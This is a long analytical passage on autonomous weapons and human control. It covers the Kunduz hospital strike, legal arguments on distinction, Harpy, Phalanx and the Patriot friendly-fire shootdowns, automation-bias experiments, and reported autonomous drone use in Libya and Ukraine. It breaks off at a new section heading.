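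Sixteen US service members, including a general, faced possible discipline. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining, and boards reviewed three aircrew members' certification to fly. Senior commanders chose administrative measures because they considered the errors unintentional. MSF had argued that the attack was a war crime (Texas Public Radio, 2016). US Central Command accepted that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but argued that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

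The ground commander didn't know he was attacking a hospital, so "unintentional" is accurate about that, but it is less accurate about his order to fire. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, approved the finding that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by authorising an offensive strike. According to that finding, the commander knew he was exceeding his authority.

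Kunduz shows that "as good as a trained soldier" is an ambiguous standard. It could mean a soldier who follows the rules, an average soldier, or the tired and inexperienced people on duty that night. A weapon could perform better than those people and still be much too dangerous to use. The strike doesn't show how often trained crews make mistakes like these. People investigated it so thoroughly because it went wrong, and the same ground operation had involved 22 earlier air strikes.

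### What carries over from soldier to weapon

A commander can limit a loitering munition's area, time and targets much as she limits the platoon's, and she can give either one a list of places it must not strike. In both cases she authorises force in advance against someone she will never see. If advance authorisation were enough to make a weapon unacceptable, ordinary infantry operations would be unacceptable too.

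Critics can reply that in a platoon, a person still looks at the target before firing. The Defense Science Board's comparison between machines and service members leaves out this difference. Whether it matters depends on why human judgement is valuable. If human judgement is valuable because it prevents wrongful deaths, a machine that prevented more of them would be better. But if people have a right to have another person consider whether to kill them, a machine that made this decision alone would violate that right however few errors it made. The Kunduz evidence is relevant only to the first view.

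Understanding a purpose is harder to replicate in a machine. The lieutenant moved soldiers to the ford because she knew why she was guarding the bridge. A munition programmed to watch the bridge would keep watching it while the radar escaped along the river. Programmers could add a rule about fords, but only if someone thought of fords beforehand. A more capable planning system might work this out from the stated aim, but then the commander would have to trust it to depart from its instructions only when it should.

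That freedom also has risks. At Kunduz, people interpreted a vague purpose broadly and treated a whole compound as a target. A simpler weapon that could strike only the coordinates it received would have hit the intelligence building, whose coordinates were correct. That strike would have spared the hospital, but it would also have been unlawful, because nobody had established that the building was a military objective.

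Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the aircraft's commander had a duty to seek clarification when the ground commander's intent suggested an unauthorised attack. The crew had the information to do so, because the stated reason for the strike was to defend a convoy and they could see that nobody was attacking it. Engineers can build a weapon that will not fire near listed sites, or will not fire at all until someone has loaded the list. Such a lock might well have prevented the strike, even with the same crew. But it blocks only the errors that its designers anticipated, whereas a person can object to an order for a reason nobody wrote down, although this ability is of little use if people rarely exercise it.

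Software can't be punished the way a soldier can. A reprimand can damage a navigator's career, but engineers can only correct or withdraw software, which may prevent the next accident but doesn't hold anyone responsible for the last one. It is still possible to punish a commander who launched a weapon recklessly or a company that concealed a defect. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon passes reasonable tests and then kills civilians in a way that nobody should have foreseen, because perhaps nobody deserves punishment. Ordinary weapons malfunction too, but the problem grows as more of the choice of target happens after launch.

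Machines that run the same software can also share an error. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 100 munitions has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object on a given night. The expected number of mistakes is one, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more mistakes is less than one in ten million. But if all the munitions share a flaw and meet the same conditions, there is a 1% chance of 100 mistakes. For *n* weapons, the variance in the number of mistakes is *n* times as large when errors always occur together as when they are independent. Real errors would fall somewhere between these two cases.

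Human errors are not independent either. At Kunduz the controller relied on the commander, the crew relied on the controller, and all of them relied on an Afghan description of a building that none of the Americans on the ground could see. Engineers who find a flaw in shared software can fix it in every weapon, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. But the engineers may find the flaw only after the weapons have made the same mistake in many places.

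### Whether critics hold weapons to the wrong standard

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review in December 2025, argues that distinction is a legal rule about attacks rather than weapons. On this view, critics misunderstand the law when they say, as they often do, that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A bomb can't tell them apart either, but armies may lawfully drop one on a military target. The law does forbid weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but few autonomous weapons are like that. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends on the weapon's reliability, where a commander uses it and the civilians likely to be there.

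The article treats surrender in a similar way. The law protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so an attacker doesn't have to guess at unexpressed intentions. The article claims that some autonomous platforms can already recognise visible signs of surrender, such as raised hands and abandoned rifles. The law also protects the wounded who "should be recognized" as unable to defend themselves. Under the Rendulic Rule, which came out of the trials after the Second World War, what an attacker should recognise depends on the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench may see that an enemy is helpless when a pilot can't, and the law doesn't require the pilot to recognise it.

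Kunduz is a difficult case for this approach. On 30 September, 65 of the hospital's 130 patients were Taliban combatants. The law protected them because they were incapacitated, but wounded men in hospital beds don't raise their hands or wave a flag. Even if software had correctly identified them as Taliban fighters, attacking them would have been wrong. Relying on commanders to keep such software away from hospitals may not solve this, because the US commander didn't know that a hospital was there.

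The article's central example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside and an office building next door. It supposes that the headquarters is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside and might harm people in the office building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but would also shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that the commander would have to use the drone because the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians.

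Critics may object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. The article argues that the drone can't attack anyone because it isn't an agent. It only executes a process, and the person who launched it was attacking the headquarters.

The best reply is that this argument describes the attack too broadly. The drone leaves the building standing and attacks particular people inside. If commandos entered and shot everyone holding something with a long handle, they could hardly defend themselves by saying their target was the headquarters. They would have to judge each person. If a machine can't make that judgement in the legal sense, the commander who sends it has to judge everyone inside before launch, and he doesn't know which of them will be holding a mop. Commandos may also be a fairer comparison than a bomb. The drone does less harm than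 a bomb that kills everyone, but if the army could safely send soldiers who would shoot fewer civilians than the drone, the same duty to minimise harm would favour sending the soldiers.

Under the Rendulic Rule, the user of a weapon with poor sensors might also seem to owe less care, because less information is available. The duty to take precautions limits this reduction, since commanders must also take care when choosing the weapon. Hickman took that approach to the Kunduz strike, holding that both the ground commander and the aircraft's commander had a duty to know that the compound was protected, and had the means to find out.

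The article argues persuasively against the claim that distinction makes every autonomous weapon unlawful. It is less persuasive about the headquarters. The drone looks safer by the numbers, but that doesn't settle whether the commander may knowingly send a weapon that will single out civilians. The article also accepts that some weapons will be unlawful in some places, so the practical disagreement is mostly about which weapons and where.

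### Meaningful human command and advance control directives

Hepworth and colleagues prefer the term "meaningful human command" because, they argue, "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. In Australian doctrine, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and the job is to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. They expect the human role to shift from control towards command as machines become more capable.

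This is a fair description of the platoon, since the company commander didn't control the private's rifle but was clearly in command. It also draws attention to decisions made well before the strike. Hickman's criticisms of the Kunduz planning were largely about command, including the missing written order and the 24-hour plan that ran for days.

But mission command depends on subordinates who share the commander's understanding and whom she has reason to trust. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines "Yes and No" on several of its principles. If a weapon can't understand a purpose, "commanding" it means choosing its settings before launch, which is still control, exercised earlier. The new term would be misleading if a commander used it to claim that a machine given only parameters deserves the kind of trust that soldiers earn. For weapons that can't interpret intent, "command"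 is mostly a new name for the same problem, although it does make clear that a particular person must answer for the settings.

The philosopher Kate Devitt proposed a more specific method in 2023, the advance control directive. She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. People would work out in advance what an autonomous system may do, and in which circumstances, during operations too fast or too long for human attention. For the munition over the valley, a directive might name the radar type, the search area and a one-hour limit, forbid attacks near the airfield, and require the munition to crash harmlessly if it could no longer determine its position.

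A directive would give people time to deliberate and leave a record of who authorised what. It could also expire, so that extending permission from one day to four would require a new decision. At Kunduz, a directive forbidding any strike without the current no-strike list would probably have saved the hospital if the aircraft had enforced it.

The medical comparison has limits. Patients consent to risks to themselves, but the people a munition might hit have not consented. A doctor can also read a directive at the bedside and ask whether the patient had this situation in mind. Nobody asks that question after a munition is launched, so its directive has to consist of conditions that its sensors can check. The hospital at Kunduz met one such condition, "a walled compound with an arched gate on the north side."

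## Harpy, Phalanx and Patriot: weapons that already choose targets

Weapons that attack when their sensors detect certain conditions have existed for about eighty years. In May 1943 US forces first used Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that steered towards the noise of a German submarine. Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and turned towards the sound of a ship's propeller. In 1945 the US Navy used the Bat, a glide bomb that homed in on ships by radar. People call these fire-and-forget weapons because nobody has to steer them after launch.

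The former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the Pentagon counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person picks the target before firing. Users of the early ones had little choice but to do so. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) note in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a submarine crew had to find a ship before firing a Zaunkönig, because the torpedo couldn't search a wide area and would have been wasted if fired into open sea. Harpy, Phalanx and Patriot, by contrast, can attack objects that nobody has picked out.

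### Harpy: hours of searching

Israel's Harpy works much like the loitering munition over the valley. It flies a search pattern while its receiver scans for radar signals, and it dives into a radar that meets its criteria. People choose the kind of radar and the search area before launch, but nobody checks afterwards which radar the Harpy has found or what is next to that radar.

Scharre and Horowitz compare Harpy with HARM, a US missile that also homes in on radars. HARM has a range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can fly 500 km at no more than 185 km/h, which takes at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. Its receiver need not be any more sophisticated than HARM's. A pilot has to fire HARM at a known radar, or it will probably run out of fuel without finding one, whereas Harpy's user only needs to think there may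 be radars in the area.

This endurance makes the weapon useful. A radar crew can try to hide from HARM by switching off for five minutes, but it can't defend its airspace if it switches off for three hours. However, if the enemy parks the radar beside a clinic during those three hours, the officer who approved the search won't know. In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview, Michael Horowitz notes that even an ordinary homing missile may strike a radar on the roof of a school or hospital. But the pilot who fires that missile has a particular radar in mind and can ask about it first.

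### Phalanx: seconds to respond

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship against missiles. Its radar tracks objects flying towards the ship, and a computer checks their speed and course against limits that people set in advance. In automatic mode, the gun fires at objects that meet these criteria. People decide when to switch this mode on. According to Horowitz, an operator might do so when too many missiles are approaching at once. He estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, many of them automated defences like this one.

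The crew has too little time to approve each shot. If the radar picks up a missile 5 km away, a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, arrives in about 17 seconds. At 800 metres per second, it arrives in about 6 seconds.

The crew has less time than that, because the gun must hit the missile before it reaches the ship. If the gun has to open fire when the missile is 1.5 km away, the crew has about 12 seconds to decide about the slower missile and just over 4 seconds for the faster one. If an operator needs 5 seconds to read the screen, decide and press a button, they could approve fire against two slow missiles arriving together but not three, and they would be too late to approve it against even one fast missile. The 1.5 km and the 5 seconds are assumptions, but changing either slightly wouldn't help much against several fast missiles.

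The arithmetic therefore supports automatic fire only against missiles that are fast or numerous. It also limits the human veto. Scharre and Horowitz accept that supervisors of such defences may be unable to stop a wrongful attack in time, although they can shut the system down before it makes another.

Phalanx and Harpy both look for a narrow type of target, but Phalanx has much less opportunity to hit the wrong one. It fires only at objects close to the ship, and only while the crew leaves the automatic mode on. The crew can check for friendly aircraft just before switching it on, and that check is likely to stay accurate for the next few minutes. Phalanx also responds to behaviour that is itself evidence of an attack, since few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship. Harpy responds to a radar's signal, which may be the same whether or not the radar is threatening anyone.

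But an object that seems to be flying at the defenders isn't always attacking them, as Patriot crews found in 2003.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar tracks an object, and the computer classifies it by its path and other characteristics, for example as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). In a process called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), Patriot also sends out a coded signal that equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew sees the computer's conclusions as symbols on a screen.

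In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where objects are far easier to mistake for one another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

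That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. Patriot reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but didn't shoot any down, and the Army left the war very confident in the system. It then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley urged caution about the automatic mode, without success.

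### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot sent an IFF signal and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired a missile that killed both the pilot and the navigator.

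The Royal Air Force held an inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. It found several contributory causes:

- **Classification.** Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
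- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into this battery's equipment.
- **Communications.** Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
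- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, by which it means that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that a machine chose the target. The crew had followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry criticised for doing too little to protect friendly aircraft.

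The crew's decision added little to the computer's. They had no independent way of seeing the Tornado, and the missing IFF reply reached them through the same system that had misclassified the aircraft. They had a minute, compared with seconds for a Phalanx operator, but the extra time was useful only if they had something else to check and a reason to doubt the symbol. The US Army found a similar weakness in its own training. Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft, according to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

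### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer overseeing several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready, without a further order. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been. A US Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

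An Army board of inquiry found that the tactical director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The board was right that the missile could be stopped, but the director hadn't realised that his order would start an attack, so he had no reason to be ready to stop one.

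### A veto on paper

A veto is real only if the person holding it knows that an attack is about to happen, has some information that doesn't come from the machine, and has enough time to use it. The tactical director and the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado both had formal authority over the weapon, but the director didn't know that he was starting an attack. The crew knew, but they had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against.

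Hawley says that for roughly 20 years the law had required the US military to keep automated air defences under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

He also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

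The Defense Science Board (2005) was more hopeful. It found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software, an approach better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war they were fighting. It recommended giving operators more control, better displays and better training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix IFF and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. These last two measures seem especially useful because they would leave operators fewer mistakes to catch.

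More human control can also leave people undefended. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The order made another accident less likely, but there often isn't time to ask permission to shoot down a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

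Patriot had been very effective until then. The Board reports that batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at least eight and probably all of them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two wrongful attacks amount to about one per 20,500 sorties, but they make up 18% of the 11 attacks that Hawley counts, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

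The gap between these two rates matters for testing. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and nothing else had changed, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of all attacks. A test with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft could make Patriot look very safe, even though it would be dangerous with many friendly aircraft in the sky. The rate per sortie is only a rough guide, since many aircraft never flew near a battery and the second shootdown began with interference.

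### Automation bias and the experiments on it

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the first kind of mistake when they accepted the symbol on their screen.

It is less clear that the Patriot crew's own bias was at fault. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes an operator's bias from a procedure that tells operators to trust a machine too much. The Army had taught the crew to trust the system, so warning individual operators about automation bias would have left much of the problem in place.

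People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Simply teaching crews to distrust their equipment could therefore cause accidents like this one.

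Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to such advice in an experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Russia, the United States, Britain, France and Sweden. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and parts of the aircraft hidden.

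In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this overconfidence. The rate also differed by skill at the task. It was 18% for people who had got every practice round right and more than 25% for those who had got none right.

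Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because the advice was often correct. Participants got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often people defer when they shouldn't.

Kahn and colleagues measured wrongful deference more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

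Across all trials, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%). Some people who didn't follow it may have distrusted the AI, and others may have been sure of their own answer.

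This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were students who volunteered for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public. Adjusting for such differences helps, but cadets may differ from other young people in ways the survey didn't measure. None of the cadets had spent hours watching a quiet screen before they had to decide, as a Patriot crew might.

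Less reassuringly, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the public hardly responded to the description. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but Patriot crews also believed their system was reliable, and it was much less reliable in crowded airspace than they thought. Good performance can itself make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

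### How far the record extends

By 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing defences that can fire by themselves under an operator's supervision. Scharre and Horowitz note that these defences attack objects, not people, and protect bases or vehicles with people in or near them. The operators are close enough to disable them by hand. This is fairly good evidence that armed forces can use a weapon that is fully autonomous in the functional sense when very few friendly or civilian objects could match its target criteria. The US directive on autonomy exempts some of these defences from its extra review. But the Patriot shootdowns show that the surroundings can make even these defences dangerous.

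There is much less evidence about how weapons that search perform in war, even after decades in service. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly a search pattern if it didn't find a ship where its crew expected one, entered US service in the early 1980s and left in the 1990s. According to Work, nobody ever used it in combat. In 1979 the US Navy introduced CAPTOR, a deep-water mine designed to listen for submarines and release a torpedo at a hostile one. It was meant for a war with the Soviet Union, which never happened.

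Even a perfect record can leave a lot of doubt about a weapon's error rate. If the weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent uses, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty uses without a mistake are therefore compatible with an error rate of 5%. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, and that record made the Army overconfident.

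The Pentagon faced this uncertainty with LOCAAS, a small munition designed to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for vehicles that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but Work reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in longer searches or over larger areas. A data link could have let an operator supervise it but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

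Work thinks better software could now change this judgement. He cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to mistaken identity. People made most of those mistakes, and he expects AI to help prevent some such mistakes. That is a good reason to compare new systems, including drones that recognise targets from images, with people doing the same task. Phalanx's long service is weak evidence of how such a comparison would turn out, because its computer only has to recognise fast objects approaching a ship.

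## Libya, Ukraine and Gaza: what machines could do and what people decided

Patriot crews use a console setting to change how much their weapon may do by itself. For a small drone that recognises targets from camera images, a software option or a commander's order serves the same purpose, and people outside the unit rarely see either. Accounts of recent wars often fail to distinguish between what such a drone can do, what its users let it do and what outsiders can prove it did.

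### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a quadcopter that one soldier can carry and that dives on its target with an explosive charge. It became famous because of two sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo. The panel was describing an offensive that the UN-backed government in Tripoli began in March 2020, with Turkish help, against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar.

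The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

The "or" in this passage means that remotely piloted aircraft might have made any or all of the attacks. A munition that doesn't require a data link may still have one, or may lose it after a person has picked the target. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike, and the panel's annex on the drone is a one-page infographic. The panel also listed an Israeli Harpy among the weapons supplied to the government's side, so the "other loitering munitions" may have included one that finds and attacks radars by itself.

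Several publications nevertheless suggested in 2021 that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge in which James Vincent pointed out that the panel hadn't said this. Even Vincent thought the panel meant that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but the casualties in the panel's text are Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems.

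STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike, EurAsian Times reported. He said the company used autonomy only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. STM's product page, *KARGU*, likewise describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator".

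In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya multiple times, but said that the drones acted autonomously only on the way to the target area and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

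All these people had reasons to deny the story, since the panel was accusing Turkey of breaking the embargo and STM wanted to export the drone. But the denials could still be true. Al-Monitor reports that the Kargu-2 has an autonomous mode in which users can program it to attack without a data link. The evidence from Libya is consistent both with users switching this mode on and with users following an order not to use it.

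Wreckage probably wouldn't show whether a drone had been used autonomously. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". He thought the panel had "heavily" implied that machine learning played a part in the attacks. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the battle, which makes it hard to attribute any particular death to a drone.

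STM's more recent statements make the Kargu harder to classify, though they don't show what its software could do in Libya in 2020. STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus under a single operator had attacked targets with live warheads during a Turkish exercise in May. It claimed that the swarm had detected and classified targets autonomously, and Güleryüz called the result "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The company also described the targets as "designated", which suggests that people had at least decided in advance what the swarm would attack. STM's newer brochure, *Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System*, describes a version that finds radio emitters autonomously but attacks them with a "man-in-the-loop".

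### Steering after jamming cuts the radio link

Jamming has been the main reason for giving drones more autonomy in Ukraine. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Russian and Ukrainian jammers drown out the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands. The link often fails in the last kilometre before the target, because jammers tend to be near what they protect and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

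One answer is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. This keeps the pilot in control, but, as Michael Horowitz points out in the interview with Schneider, somebody can cut the cable. The other answer is terminal guidance, or "last-mile autonomy", which typically works like this:

1. While the link still works, the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, for example by placing a box around a truck.
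2. The software stores the pattern inside the box and searches for it in each new video frame.
3. It measures how far the pattern is from the drone's line of flight and turns the drone to close the gap, many times a second.
4. If the link fails, the pilot's screen goes blank, but the software keeps steering until the drone hits the truck.

A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre to its target in 36 seconds. If jamming cuts the link at the start of that kilometre, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the targeted truck or the driver raises his hands. Because a person has recently seen the particular target, most of these drones are closer to a homing missile than to the Harpy, which searches for hours.

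The camera limits how well the software can check what it is following. If the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a truck 7 metres long, seen from the side, is about 4 pixels wide at 1 km and 13 at 300 metres. A person half a metre wide is about 1 pixel wide at 300 metres. Better cameras and zoom lenses help, but software can usually follow a vehicle from much further away than it can tell whether a person is holding a rifle.

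Terminal guidance seems to make drones hit far more often. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for the US think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20% for manually piloted drones and 70 to 80% for drones that can navigate autonomously. She estimated that a unit might need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine. The two estimates roughly agree, because a success rate of 15% means about seven attempts per success on average, and a rate of 75% means between one and two.

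These wartime estimates don't come from a controlled trial, and the gain presumably depends on how heavy the jamming is. Transformer reports that such drones are still less accurate than skilled humans. Both claims can be true if the software is more accurate than a pilot whose screen has gone blank but less accurate than a good pilot with a clear picture. A hit in these figures means only that the drone reached its target, whether or not the pilot chose a lawful one.

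It is harder to decide what the drone should do when its software loses the truck behind smoke or trees. Engineers can make it crash, fly on to the truck's last known position, or look for the truck again and pick the best match, which may be a different truck. Horowitz mentions that some Ukrainian weapons may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. If a drone with such a library is allowed to replace a lost target with another, it has begun to select targets, even if the pilot and the manufacturer still think of it as finishing a human's attack.

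### Spiderweb, the Bumblebee and the V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones' software could adjust the flight path after the signal failed, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Parked military aircraft suit this method because they are large, stationary and easy to recognise, and planners can study them on satellite images for months. The software partly determined which aircraft a drone hit or where it hit them, but people had chosen the airfield.

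Companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt have supplied Ukraine with the Bumblebee, a drone that leaves less to software. A person selects the target, and the drone can then complete the attack by itself, including the final dive. Transformer quotes the New York Times as reporting that weapons able to "discern, identify, rank and pursue" many kinds of target independently, with real endurance, "have yet to appear".

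Russia's V2U may be an exception, at least in part. Russia began using this loitering munition in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Just Security says it can operate where jamming prevents radio control and can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it is autonomous under the US definition, whereas the Bumblebee is semi-autonomous. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russia's use of weapons as reckless, but it can also recover and examine crashed drones. A recovered drone can show whether its computer is able to select targets, but it is much weaker evidence of how often Russian units use that ability or what they set the drone to look for.

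*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test near the town of Chasiv Yar, reportedly in mid-2024, that became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that ten drones entered a "Terminator mode", cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without any human deciding whom to attack. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed his claim.

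Kokhanovskyy may well know what happened, but as a developer he also benefits from a reputation for advanced drones. Official policy doesn't establish what happened either. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine does not officially field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Read literally, that would rule out terminal guidance, which Ukrainian drones already use. Either the rule is narrower than this description or units don't follow it.

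WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report on the 2026 negotiations in Geneva, says that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. That description seems too simple for a drone that completes its dive after losing contact with its operator, though it may be right that people still choose nearly all the targets. The public evidence that machines have chosen human targets in Ukraine consists mainly of one side's account of a Russian drone and one developer's account of a secret test.

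### Altius and permission by design

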